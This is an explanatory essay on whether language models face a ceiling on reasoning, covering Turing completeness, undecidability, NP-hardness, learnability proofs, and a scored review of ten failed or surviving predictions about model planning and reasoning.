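Given suitable parameters or a suitable prompt, a transformer with unlimited steps and memory is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any procedure that a computer can. If such a transformer could not solve a problem, no other computer could either. Such limits exist, but it would take much more argument to conclude from them that useful reasoning has a ceiling.

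### What Turing completeness assumes

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that for every Turing machine there is a transformer that simulates it. Their method resembles Merrill and Sabharwal's later simulation. The transformer always has one layer for reading the input and three for writing the output, but its width depends on the machine. To simulate a machine with 15 states and two symbols, it needs 49 numbers at each position, and some machines of about that size can run any program.

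The proof makes three assumptions that no real model meets. The transformer can write without limit, its attention puts all its weight on the best match, and its internal numbers can have any number of digits. The transformer needs unlimited digits to tell positions apart. Without position information, the transformers in the proof respond only to the proportions of symbols in the input. They give the same output for "ab" and "aabb", so they can't determine whether the number of a's is even. A fixed number of digits allows only finitely many position labels, and Pérez and colleagues showed that the transformers are then no longer Turing complete.

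Unlimited writing is a more important idealisation than the assumption about digits, because Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation needs only log precision.

### Turning an existing model into a universal computer

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested whether an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, can act as a universal computer without changes to its parameters. They used a Lag system, a simple model of computation from 1963 that consists of a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, finds the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The researchers constructed a Lag system with 2,027 rules that can run any program, then found a single set of instructions with which Gemini applied all the rules correctly.

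A finite test is enough here because each request contains only the instructions and two symbols, and the model always picks its highest-scoring token. If it applies a rule correctly once, it will do so every time, so a longer computation does not raise the chance of an error.

The string can be longer than the context window, so something outside the model has to manage it as a queue, as in the scheme from Cui and colleagues. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as a natural extension of text generation, but it could equally count as outside memory. The computer is also very slow. On a string of n symbols, moving a marker one place to the left takes n − 1 requests, while moving it one to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1. With 1,000 symbols, one move to the right takes almost a billion requests.

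Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, obtained the same result for Meta's Llama 4 with 1,857 rules. They then obtained it for untrained networks with random parameters, for which they trained only a codebook that translates symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. They concluded that training makes a language model easier to program in ordinary language but isn't what makes it universal. In their view, the failures that researchers report can't be due to inherent computational limits, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour.

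This is a good answer to the claim that a language model could never compute something that other computers can, however many steps it took, but it is a poor defence of a model that fails a reasoning test. A random network contains no information about the rules, so everything specific to them came from the codebook. Similarly, if a prompt spells out the whole algorithm, the person who wrote it has done the hardest part, which is finding a method. A laptop with no software is also a universal computer, but it can't solve a logic puzzle until someone writes a program for it.

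### A fixed window and no outside memory

Without outside memory, a model is a finite-state machine, a device that can be in only a fixed number of states. Its next token depends only on the text in its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1 million, there are 10^5,000,000 ways to fill the window. If the model always picks its highest-scoring token and never stops, the contents of the window must eventually recur, and from then on the model repeats itself. No finite-state machine can check whether the brackets match in texts of every length, because the number of open brackets it would have to track has no upper limit.

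A laptop is a finite-state machine too. With 16 gigabytes of memory and no other storage, it has about 10^38,000,000,000 possible states, and it can't check that brackets match in texts of every length either. Programmers still think of it as a general-purpose computer because programs rarely stop for lack of states. Kolaitis and Sengupta likewise describe unlimited input length as a useful abstraction for studying transformers. The window matters when a task needs more memory than the window holds, which is a token-budget limit that outside storage can remove.

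### Problems that no program can solve

Three results about computers in general also apply to transformers. Only undecidability would still be a limit if steps and memory were unlimited.

| Result | What it rules out | Unproved assumption | Would unlimited steps help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Any method that is right in every case, for certain problems | None | No |
| Time hierarchy theorem | A fast method for certain problems that slow methods can solve | None | Yes |
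| NP-hardness | A fast method that is right in every case, for thousands of practical problems | P ≠ NP | Yes |

The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. When D receives its own text, H's prediction about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

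A language model and the software that runs it together form a program, so like any other program they can't solve the halting problem, no matter how the model is trained or how long its chain of thought is. But this result rules out only a method that answers correctly for every program. A model can still correctly determine whether many programs stop, and it can answer "don't know" for the rest. It can also decide whether any program stops within a million steps, by running it for that many steps.

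Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets a related limit on proof. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies this result to language models, including models combined with software that checks their answers. The paper acknowledges that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if that reasoning is modeled as a finite formal system. Mathematicians have still done a great deal of useful work, so incompleteness alone is no reason to expect models to achieve less than people can.

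Anyone who claims that a ceiling applies to machines but not to people would have to argue that human thought goes beyond computation, or at least beyond any computation that people could build. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) take roughly this position in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that human-level general AI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence arises from complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They reject the reply that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, and attribute rising benchmark scores partly to test questions in the training data and badly designed tests.

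A machine may reason well even if nobody can model a human being accurately. Chess programs beat every human player without simulating one. In 2026, AI systems proved long-open mathematical conjectures, and leaked test questions can't explain this because there were no published solutions to copy. It is harder to test Landgrebe and Smith's position on open-ended environments that keep changing in ways past data don't reveal. The proofs don't settle this part of the position because mathematics is not such an environment.

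### Problems that are solvable but slow

The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems need long computations. One is deciding whether a program stops within t steps, where t is a number with up to n binary digits. Running the program for up to t steps always gives the answer, but this can take up to about 2ⁿ steps. The theorem implies that no method can solve every case of this problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the input. If t has 100 binary digits, running the program could take about 10³⁰ steps, or roughly 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

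For a language model, this amounts to a token-budget limit that no training can remove. Le and colleagues' hierarchy theorem gives the counterpart for chains of thought. They leave open whether a transformer can solve more problems with a budget larger only by logarithmic factors, as a Turing machine can with extra time.

Chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on game length, is a more natural example. Finding out which side can force a win takes time that grows exponentially with n. People and programs still play excellent chess on the ordinary board, because good play doesn't require solving the game.

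NP-hardness affects many more practical problems. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make every condition on a list hold. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in early December 2026.

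### Worst cases and ordinary ones

These results are about the worst case, so a problem counts as hard if every fast method fails on some inputs, even if those inputs never come up in practice. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that none was shorter. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Their method ruled out nearly all of them without checking each one, by proving lower bounds on route length.

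A perfect answer is often unnecessary too. A delivery company can save plenty of fuel with a route 2% longer than the shortest, and fast methods often find routes that good.

Some hard cases do matter in practice, though. Modern encryption depends on problems that cryptographers believe are hard for almost all randomly chosen keys. If they are right, no method of reasoning will let a language model read a well-encrypted message without the key in a reasonable time. This would be a ceiling on a useful task, but it would apply equally to people and to every other classical computer.

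Anyone who wants to derive a ceiling on useful reasoning from NP-hardness would have to show that the cases people care about are hard and that approximate answers are not good enough. To predict that models will do worse than people, they would also have to explain why people can avoid the same difficulty.

### Is human-level cognition too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply complexity theory to learning instead of problem-solving. They claim to have proved that creating human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow astronomically as situations become more complex. AI systems built in the next few decades would then be at best "decoys" that resemble human thinking only in undemanding tests.

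Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has unlimited, perfect data about what people do in different situations. She can use any learning method, present or future, but must produce a program below a certain size. The program only has to choose humanlike behaviour slightly more often than chance would, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time.

The proof compares this task with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The data in that problem are pairs, each made up of a string of bits and a single bit. Either some small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly from the string, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin flip. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no fast method can always tell which is the case, under standard assumptions. The argument then has three steps:

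1. Suppose a fast learning method for Dr Ingenia's task exists.
2. Give it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, and test the program it produces on new data.
3. If the program clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the learning method can't exist.

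The proof's second step is the crucial one. It assumes that a method for learning human behaviour would also work on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, but those data can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. Van Rooij and colleagues write that the problem has "no special connection to human cognition". Their theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, but it doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that are hard to learn.

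Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, makes this objection using image recognition as an example. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would also rule out learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability problem hard because satisfiability in general is NP-hard. Some satisfiability problems are easy. For example, a fast method solves all those in which each condition involves at most two variables.

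The original paper's defence is that Dr Ingenia has an easier job than any real engineer, so the real job must be at least as hard. Perfect data make the job easier, but having to cope with arbitrary patterns makes it harder, and the proof doesn't show that the job as a whole is easier than learning from people.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour. It would also have to account for how learning methods suit some patterns better than others, as some neural networks suit images. One could argue that people can follow any algorithm, so their behaviour includes patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become easier if the data include what they write down. Kim and Suzuki's result on hidden parities supports this reply, since intermediate answers made an otherwise infeasible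 task learnable. This doesn't prove that human-level cognition is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does.

A valid proof would also have limited implications for reasoning, because it would be about imitating people, and a system can solve problems correctly in ways that no person would. The paper's prediction that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations is compatible with high accuracy. There are 2ⁿ situations that take n bits to describe, so even a system that is right in 99.9% of them is wrong in exponentially many.

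### Hardness that appears as a cost

A hard problem may take a model longer to solve without making its answer wrong. Lai, Bao and colleagues studied this in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (September 2026), using four kinds of looped model, which rerun their layers on a hidden state until it settles on an answer. The tasks included Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. For each puzzle, the researchers started a model from many slightly different hidden states and counted the loops it needed.

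On hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state could increase the number of loops by orders of magnitude. A map of the solving times formed a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale. Slow runs stayed near almost-correct answers for a long time before reaching the solution. These answers included dead ends in a maze and Sudoku grids with a repeated digit. Lai and colleagues note that puzzles with constraints are often hardest when they are solvable but have few routes to the solution.

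They also followed a small looped transformer through its training on sets of eight equations with eight unknowns, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the network settled smoothly on an answer that was usually wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, it began to solve the equations, and the slow, erratic runs appeared. The network still moved toward wrong answers but no longer stayed at them permanently, so it took longer on hard problems. The erratic behaviour came only from unknowns that required several steps of elimination, not from those that the network could find by direct substitution.

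Lai and colleagues call such slowdowns an inevitable consequence of problem hardness, but their evidence doesn't establish that. Ordinary elimination solves eight equations in a few hundred operations, so the long detours came from the method the network had learned rather than from the problem itself. The study also didn't test language models that write a chain of thought.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from given facts and rules. Accuracy fell as the proofs became deeper, especially for statements that did follow. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote only slightly more on deeper problems and stayed below 20,000 tokens. Qwen3.5 kept writing more as depth increased, but this didn't necessarily improve its reasoning. Qwen3.6-27B's output peaked at depths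 of 8 to 10 and levelled off at about 40,000 tokens, although it could have written 82,000. In these models, harder problems did not reliably lead to longer reasoning before accuracy fell, so the length of the reasoning is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

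## How did well-known predictions fare, and did confusing the limits cause their failure?

Many predictions of a ceiling on language model reasoning have failed since 2020. One explanation is that forecasters treated evidence about a single forward pass, or about a capped output, as evidence about everything a trained system can do. A claim can be right about one forward pass but wrong about a model that writes thousands of tokens. Later accounts often leave out which the author meant, so we need the original wording to test this explanation.

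### What Minsky and Papert claimed in 1969

The standard precedent is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert about an early kind of neural network. According to the popular story, they proved that neural networks can't compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A perceptron in the book has a set of detectors that each examine some points of a picture, and a final unit that adds up their weighted results and compares the total with a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved more general theorems about how many points the largest detector must examine. For parity, it must examine every point. To determine whether a figure is connected, it must examine more and more points as the picture grows. XOR is parity for two points, so detectors that examine two points can compute it.

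These theorems still hold. The book also discusses serial algorithms that can check whether a figure is connected by working through it step by step, so it does not confuse a limit on one parallel computation with a limit on all computation. It was wrong about networks with more layers. It reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" to such networks, and called for research to confirm or reject that judgment. In the 1980s, researchers showed that backpropagation, a training method, could teach these networks XOR and small parity problems. The failed prediction was a guess about training and was labelled as one, but many readers later remembered it as a proof.

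### Constant time per token

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is probably the best-known advocate of the view that language models can't plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A footnote gives the example of asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. No procedure can settle every question of this kind, yet the model outputs yes or no as quickly as it would for an easy question.

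This is a good argument about a model that answers immediately, but it fails for longer outputs because a model can write more tokens when a problem is harder. An ordinary processor also takes roughly constant time per instruction, yet it can run planning programs because it executes more instructions for harder problems. The footnote addresses this objection by excluding chains of thought, on the grounds that asking for steps changes the original prompt or training. But the paper's conclusion, that models cannot plan "by themselves", is not limited to answers without chains of thought.

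The group also had evidence that didn't depend on this argument. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal, and prompting for a chain of thought helped little. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to graph-colouring problems, the results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. These models planned badly even with room to write, so "LLMs can't plan" was close to the truth for the models of early 2024.

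### PlanBench scores up to the newest models

Kambhampati's group released the PlanBench benchmark in 2022, soon after GPT-3, and kept testing new models on it. Its main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems that have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 moves to solve. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same problems but disguises the names of the actions and objects. A conventional planning program isn't affected by the disguise and solves every problem in well under a second.

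The table combines scores from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) with newer ones from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). For the first four models, it shows the better of the results from two kinds of prompt.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4.3% |
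| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 63% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 97% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, did far better than earlier models on both versions. It did much worse on bigger problems, solving only 24% of those with 6 to 20 blocks that required at least 20 moves. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that its use of reasoning tokens levelled off on hard problems and suggested that a cap might be lowering its scores, so part of this ceiling may have been a token-budget limit. The model also correctly identified only 27% of impossible problems.

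The two newest scores are less certain. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade the answers, and its grades for the same set of GPT-5.4 plans varied by several percentage points between runs. GPT-5.4 also scored oddly low, averaging 28% over four PlanBench tasks while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. The way the researchers ran GPT-5.4 may explain the low score better than any limit on what it can do.

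*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, later updated with models from 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested models without tools on 360 newly written problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, compared with 234 for the best of the conventional planners, which had 30 minutes per problem. GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had not trained as a reasoning model, solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none.

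Replacing all the names with random strings only reduced Gemini's total to 231. Its chains of thought showed that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But it solved only seven fewer problems across the other four domains, which it never recognised, so memory of familiar tasks can't explain most of its success.

Conventional planners are still much cheaper to run, and they did far better in some domains. In the planetary rover domain, the best conventional planner solved 34 of 45 problems and Gemini solved 16. *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about spatial relations such as enclosure, found that every model did worse at planning actions than at answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% on the questions and 60% on the planning. Models can clearly plan, though they are still relatively weak at it.

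### Are reasoning models a new kind of system?

One defence of the earlier claim is that it applied only to ordinary language models, not to models like o1. Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models and called it a large reasoning model. On this view, o1's success does not refute the claim.

The defence was reasonable in September 2024, when OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also reported o1's successes, including 94% on a set of delivery problems. If "language model" means a model without this extra training, the measurements still support the claim, since GPT-4.1 scored 20 out of 360.

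But the defence doesn't work for the argument that constant time per token rules out planning, because that argument would apply to reasoning models too. A reasoning model is also an autoregressive transformer, so it generates each token from the text so far and, for a given length of text, spends the same amount of computation on every token.

Kambhampati no longer treats the two as fundamentally different. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he describes reasoning models as language models with more specific training and says, "There is no extra magic." He now hypothesizes that they stitch together remembered patterns, a process somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. This hypothesis is about how models reach their answers and makes no clear prediction about which problems they will fail, so better scores can't refute it.

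### Counting a model's operations

The April 2023 LessWrong post *LLMs and computation complexity* makes a similar argument with more explicit arithmetic. A model does the same amount of work for every token, so writing n tokens takes roughly n² operations. The post concludes, "An LLM cannot solve computationally hard problems." Its main example is applying SHA-1, a standard scrambling function, to the text "abc123" 500 times in a row.

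The author tested GPT-4 and found that it sorted 100 numbers correctly. It also multiplied a three-by-three matrix by itself correctly when it wrote out the steps, but got every entry wrong when it didn't. The author presents this as support for the n² limit, since multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ operations. But when n is 3, that is only 27 multiplications and 18 additions, and the author estimates that GPT-4 used tens of trillions of operations to write out its solution, so a shortage of operations can't explain the failure. More likely, GPT-4 had not learned in training to do this calculation in one pass.

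The post calls thinking out loud "a neat trick" that is too slow to matter much. One commenter replied that people also depend on written notes for hard problems. Another pointed out that a bigger network can do more work per token, so for any fixed problem size some network would be big enough. The author accepted this second point and compared it to how people can multiply small numbers in their head but need paper for larger ones.

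The SHA-1 example shows how much the answer depends on the resources a model has. Each application has 80 rounds that must run in sequence, so 500 applications take 40,000 rounds, far more than any current model has layers. The post is therefore almost certainly right that a model can't give the answer immediately. Even at 50 tokens a round, which is probably optimistic, writing out the calculation would take 2 million tokens, about twice what the context window of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can hold. A model that can run code needs only a few lines and a fraction of a second. The post also predicted that writing code would be the most valuable skill of language models, which has held up well.

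### "Will unavoidably hallucinate"

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) turned the same idea into a theorem. It estimates that running a model takes about N²d operations, where N is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the width of the network. If a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate", according to the theorem. The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem.

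The main error is treating N²d as the total computation, when it is roughly the computation needed to read the prompt and produce one token. Each further token takes another forward pass, so the total grows with the length of the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a suitable transformer can carry out n³ steps by writing about n³ tokens.

The inequality can also fail for a single pass. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, N²d is about 4 billion, while n³ is less than 1 billion. The theorem's n³ tasks take fewer steps than N²d whenever the prompt has no more tokens than the network's width. Even when a task needs more steps than a pass can perform, a model can output "I don't know", which isn't a hallucination.

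Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limit, for two reasons. The first is that the basic operation is unchanged, which is true but irrelevant for the same reason as in Kambhampati's argument. The second, that reasoning token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks, is a good point. At one token per step, a cap of 128,000 tokens is enough for an n³ procedure only up to n = 50. But this would support a much narrower theorem, in which the limit depends on the token budget.

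The paper also argues that one agent can't check another's work on hard tasks. It says that a checker without shortcuts must compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. But a standard method from the 1960s needs only about 400 million steps, because it reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities. The paper acknowledges that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". A single model that runs several times and passes its notes to the next run should gain much of the same benefit.

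### Marcus's "knockout blow"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, responded to *The Illusion of Thinking* in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, soon after the paper appeared in June 2025. He stressed that Claude solved less than 80% of seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost none with eight disks. He concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) "seem truly remote".

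Marcus himself noted that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. This standard is coherent, but a system that meets it by writing and running a program should then count as a success. Marcus acknowledged that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses with Python code, but said they don't do so reliably. The Apple tests excluded tools, so they provided no evidence on how reliably models can do this.

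He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to cases like those in their training data and badly to cases outside it. This deeper argument doesn't depend on Hanoi. It is a serious claim about learned behaviour, since models still have trouble with problems longer than those they trained on. But it doesn't specify how far outside the training data a model must fail, or under what training, so it can't be scored. The forecast about AGI also can't be scored without an agreed definition. His more specific claim, that language models are no substitute for good conventional algorithms, still holds for many tasks because the algorithms cost less to run.

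### A 2026 claim of the same kind

Guo's thesis on the Deterministic Horizon, completed in May 2026, makes one of the strongest recent ceiling claims. It describes an accuracy ceiling "set by architecture alone" and says past a critical depth "no amount of training moves it". Guo argues that the network's depth and width limit how much information each reasoning step can move. According to the abstract, anyone can calculate the ceiling from the number of layers and the width before using the model.

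A limit on each step doesn't limit the number of steps, since the model can write down its progress and read it back. The related paper by Guo and colleagues makes a more tentative claim about the cause than the thesis does. Its fine-tuning test on one small model can't support a claim about every possible amount of training.

### Ten predictions scored

The table scores ten claims by what their evidence covered. "Limits confused" means the author mistook one kind of limit for a broader one.

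| Claim | Held fixed | Left out | Outcome by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, January 2023: models will keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought | One forward pass | Nothing, since Gao excluded written steps | Models answered both test questions, though only one model managed the harder one | Well scoped, wrong on size |
| LeCun, 2023: errors at each token doom long answers without a major redesign | A constant error rate, with no corrections | Checking, voting and better training | One system made over a million correct moves in a row | Limits confused |
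| *LLMs and computation complexity*, April 2023: "cannot solve computationally hard problems" | Work per token | The number of tokens, treated as a minor trick | True of many immediate answers, false of models that write steps or run code | Limits confused |
| "Faith and Fate", 2023: transformers "could be inherently limited" | Training by imitation | Reinforcement learning and larger fine-tuned models | Later training helped on related tasks, but long problems are still harder | Too vague to score |
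| Kambhampati and colleagues, February 2024: models "cannot, by themselves, do planning" | Time per token, and the training of the day | The number of tokens, and training to reason | Gemini 3.1 Pro beat leading planners without tools | Limits confused in the argument |
| *The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025: "current approaches" may face fundamental barriers | 64,000 tokens and no tools | Tools and later training | Newer models got further on some of the puzzles, but long procedures without tools still defeat them | Limits partly confused |
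| Marcus, June 2025: the chances of AGI "seem truly remote" | The same tests | Tools and later training | No agreed test | Too vague to score |
| Sikka and Sikka, July 2025: models "will unavoidably hallucinate" | Roughly one forward pass | The cost of all later tokens | A theorem from 2023 already contradicted it | Limits confused |
| Guo's thesis, May 2026: "no amount of training moves it" | Twelve trained models and one small fine-tuning test | Larger-scale training | Other transformers had passed similar depths on easier tasks | Limits confused |
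| He and colleagues, September 2026: a fixed number of passes can't beat a task's ceiling | A fixed number of passes | Nothing, since the claim is about that case | No known counterexample, though the ceiling for five cups assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 | Still standing |

Only three of the ten predictions clearly fit the proposed explanation: the LessWrong post, Kambhampati's argument and Sikka and Sikka's theorem. Each bases a claim about what a whole system can do on the computation used for one token. *The Illusion of Thinking* fits in part, because the output cap explains its results on the largest Hanoi puzzles. LeCun and Guo made the different mistake of treating the error rates of existing models as a permanent feature of the design. Gao did not confuse the limits, but the prediction was still wrong.

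Even in the three clear cases, the confusion may not have caused the belief. Kambhampati's group had seen poor test scores and, even without any argument about constant time, would probably have doubted that models could plan.

### Other explanations for the failures

Better training explains the change in planning scores better than extra tokens do. GPT-4 could already write out its steps in 2024, but doing so barely helped. GPT-5 solved about ten times as many problems as GPT-4.1, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on problems that require reasoning. Confusing the limits can still explain why someone thought a failure was permanent. Kambhampati and colleagues were also partly right about training. They argued that models couldn't improve by critiquing their own plans without an outside check, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often relies on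 such a check.

According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. If this were true in general, the extra tokens would not be helping by storing intermediate results. But accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues replaced finished reasoning chains with filler, so the content of the chain matters on at least some problems.

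Tools explain some of the progress but not the reversal on planning, because Corrêa's team gave the models no tools. They can still help a weaker set-up a great deal. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate problems into a formal language for a conventional planner, its score on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 33% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash gained almost nothing because it was already at 97%. Kambhampati had recommended this sort of combination in 2024, with the model proposing plans and other software checking them. Many AI agents now work in a similar way.

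Easier benchmarks could also make old predictions look worse than they were. PlanBench's standard problems are small and have been public for years, and o1-preview scored 98% on them but 24% on larger ones, so a high score can overstate a model's planning ability. But the reversal appears on Corrêa's problems too, which are new and much harder. Faulty benchmarks can also create a false ceiling. La Malfa and colleagues found that the answer key of a trip-planning test counts a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, which lowered their scores.

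Selective memory is harder to rule out. People repeat the predictions that failed spectacularly and forget dull ones that held, such as the warning from Valmeekam and colleagues that o1 offered no guarantee of a correct plan. Early enthusiasts were also wrong when they said that the models of 2022 and 2023 could plan. PlanBench showed that those models mostly couldn't. The ten claims in the table are well known or unusually explicit, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all sceptical predictions failed.

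Finally, people can underestimate the speed of progress. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median prediction was that the best AI agent would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low. She now guessed over 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. Cotra's forecast was about agents with ample resources, so confusing the limits did not cause her underestimate.

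### AI-written proofs and long deductions

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of long deduction because one false step can invalidate the whole argument. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned without Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs also come in versions for Lean.

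These results refute any claim that language model systems can't produce long, correct and original deductions, since one success is enough to refute it. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that errors must accumulate until any long argument fails. Formal proofs are an exception to Sikka and Sikka's argument that checking a task is often harder than doing it. Checking a formal proof is far easier than finding one, so a system can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that passes.

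For the same reason, the proofs are weak evidence of reliability. The public sees the successes, but not how many attempts failed or how much inference compute they took. A model can also be very good at finding proofs but poor at following a routine procedure for hundreds of steps. Bubeck dismissed the Apple results as the product of a training quirk and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Yet the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, working without tools, solved only 3 of 100 problems at depth 127 in a different test.

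### Careful authors and careless readers

Some authors stated their limits with careful conditions, which readers then dropped. This happened to Minsky and Papert, and it can happen within a single news story. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* covers the 2026 survey of reasoning failures. Peiyang Song, a co-author of the survey, says that scaling alone is unlikely to fix every failure, and that language models are "clearly part of the AGI picture". Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute then goes much further than Song, saying that "we've basically found the limits of transformers".

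This defence works for Gao and for He and colleagues, whose claims include their conditions, and partly for Dziri's team, which hedged its main conclusion. It doesn't work for the LessWrong post, which states that a model can't solve problems like the SHA-1 example and adds "Period." It also doesn't work for Sikka and Sikka, whose theorem contains the word "unavoidably", or for Guo, whose thesis dropped the caution of the earlier paper. Kambhampati's group excluded chains of thought, but in a footnote to a paper whose title begins "LLMs Can't Plan".
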